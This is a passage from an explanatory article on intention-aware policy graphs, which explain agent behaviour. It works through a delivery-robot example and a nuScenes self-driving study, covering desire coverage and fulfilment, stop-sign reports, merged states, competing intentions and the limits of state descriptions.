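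Potential intention is work in progress, and the doctoral paper reports no results for it. It will probably depend heavily on a good description. Suppose the robot notices that the lift is broken and turns back, but the description omits the lift. The log records only that the robot left to charge. Its potential is still 1, so the robot appears to have chosen not to deliver, when in fact it couldn't. The asker therefore has to check first whether the description has merged different states.

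Rare actions are also a problem, because taking the maximum favours lucky results. If the agent tried an action only once and it succeeded, that action can raise the potential to 1. Requiring a minimum number of observations for each action would help. The calculation also needs a time limit, because without one a robot that keeps returning to work could always deliver eventually.

### What turned up in driving data

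*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* applies the method to nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a car in city traffic. The researchers used 830 scenes, each about 20 seconds long with two frames per second. They described each state by eleven facts, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was ahead. NuScenes doesn't label the car's actions, so the researchers inferred these from changes in speed and steering.

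They wrote nine safe desires, such as keeping to the lane, turning left and braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Four unsafe desires covered ignoring cyclists and other two-wheeled traffic, ignoring pedestrians at low speed or at higher speeds, and ignoring stop signs. At C = 0.5, the results were:

| Desires | Coverage | Expected fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
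| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

The fulfilment figures are forecasts because they come from the graph. Lane keeping accounts for most of the coverage because the recordings contain mainly straightforward driving.

The reports of ignored stop signs use a loose definition. A car "ignores" a stop sign if it is moving near one and does anything other than brake or stop, so a car that holds its speed for one frame and brakes half a second later fulfils both "ignore stop sign" and "approach stop sign". These reports are good places to start looking for dangerous driving, but they don't establish that the car ran the signs. A stricter test would check whether the car stopped before passing the sign.

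At night, the system never reported either of the two stop-sign desires. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the car's vision may be worse in the dark, people may have labelled the signs inaccurately, or the night routes may have had no stop signs. The researchers define the two desires so that they apply in the same states and together cover every action the car can take. In each of those states, at least one desire must therefore have a value of 0.5 or more, which is enough for a report. Since neither was reported, the night-time graph can't contain any state in which the car is moving near a stop sign.

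This counts against poor vision if the signs in the description come from the map rather than the car's camera, as they appear to. *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024), a master's thesis on the same data, illustrates how the program looks for stop lines in an area of the map ahead of the car. A car that failed to detect a mapped sign would have driven past it, and the system would have reported that the car ignored it. Checking the maps of the night routes would show whether there were any signs.

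Other failures came from merging different situations into one state. The nuScenes map doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. The expected fulfilment for braking or stopping at a light was 83.6%, and they attribute most of the shortfall to green lights. They explain the unkept reports about pedestrians at crosswalks in a similar way. The pedestrian may have been in another lane, for example, or a police officer directing traffic. They suggest adding values to the pedestrian variable to separate these cases.

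The scene where another vehicle cuts in during a lane change had a different kind of error. On the recording, the car starts moving left soon after it joins the main road, but its value for changing lanes to the left rises only later. The researchers traced the delay to the map, which was missing part of a lane divider. By their definition, a car can fulfil a lane change only while it is on a divider, so the start of the manoeuvre wasn't detected. Adding desires or changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this.

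### Several intentions at once

In the same scene, after the other vehicle cuts in, the value for changing lanes to the right becomes higher than the value for changing to the left. But the car brakes, waits and then completes its original lane change, so it doesn't seem to have made the reported move to the right. The researchers suspect it was avoiding an obstacle. Montese's thesis had tested desires for avoiding obstacles, but the later paper's list of desires doesn't include them.

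Adding such a desire would improve the answer but still leave out part of the explanation. Because the method computes each intention value separately, it can return "change lanes" and "avoid the other vehicle" together, but not how they are related or which takes priority. Montese aims for an answer like this: the car intended to change lanes and stay safe because it believed it could do both, and when the other vehicle appeared, it put safety first and stopped.

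Montese plans to identify whether two intentions are independent, one hinders the other, or one helps the other. For the delivery robot, recharging hinders the current delivery but helps with later ones, so the relation can depend on how far ahead the asker looks.

Priorities should be visible in what the agent does when it could pursue either of two conflicting goals. Suppose an asker collects moments when the robot has a parcel and could either deliver it or recharge:

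| Battery | Delivers first | Recharges first |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 96 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| 20% or below | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The robot puts delivery first until its battery runs low, then recharging. Potential intention would help select these moments, because going to the charger shows nothing about the robot's priorities if it can't reach the door. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes a similar question about Overcooked as part of current research: why an agent put delivering soup ahead of adding an onion to the pot.

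Staying safe is also awkward to write as a desire, because no single action fulfils it. An asker can use a substitute such as "brake when an object is close ahead", which covers emergencies but misses the car that stays safe by keeping its distance and so never has to brake.

### Images and large state spaces

Adding facts to the description repairs many failed answers, but it also leaves less data for each combination of facts. The eleven facts about the car allow 122,880 combinations. The 830 scenes contain roughly 33,000 frames, so they could cover at most about 27% of the combinations. They actually cover far fewer, because frames half a second apart are often alike.

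The description is still coarse in places. It has a single yes-or-no entry for relevant objects ahead, so a traffic cone and a vehicle cutting in can get the same entry. In *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes*, Nowara, Manzour and Elias (2026) extract more informative facts from the same collection. For each road user, they record its motion relative to the car, its position and its collision risk, based on the time to a collision. These facts could help explain why the car braked. But adding a three-level rating of collision risk to the description would triple the number of combinations, to 368,640.

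The driving study also had the detailed maps and labels for pedestrians, vehicles and other objects that come with nuScenes. Many askers won't have these. Someone with only camera images first needs software to recognise what the images show. If the software misses a pedestrian, the described state is wrong, and the asker may mistake the car's sensible braking for erratic behaviour.

Some environments may have no short description that is good enough. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect that even the best automatic description of chess would lose information that the explanations need. Gimenez-Abalos calls the need for such descriptions one of the method's main drawbacks and is looking for ways to work with important features of states and with longer skills instead. Machine learning could help find these, but the results might be less reliable. With a policy graph built by counting, the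 asker can find a broken lift by tracing the probabilities back to the recorded moments behind them.
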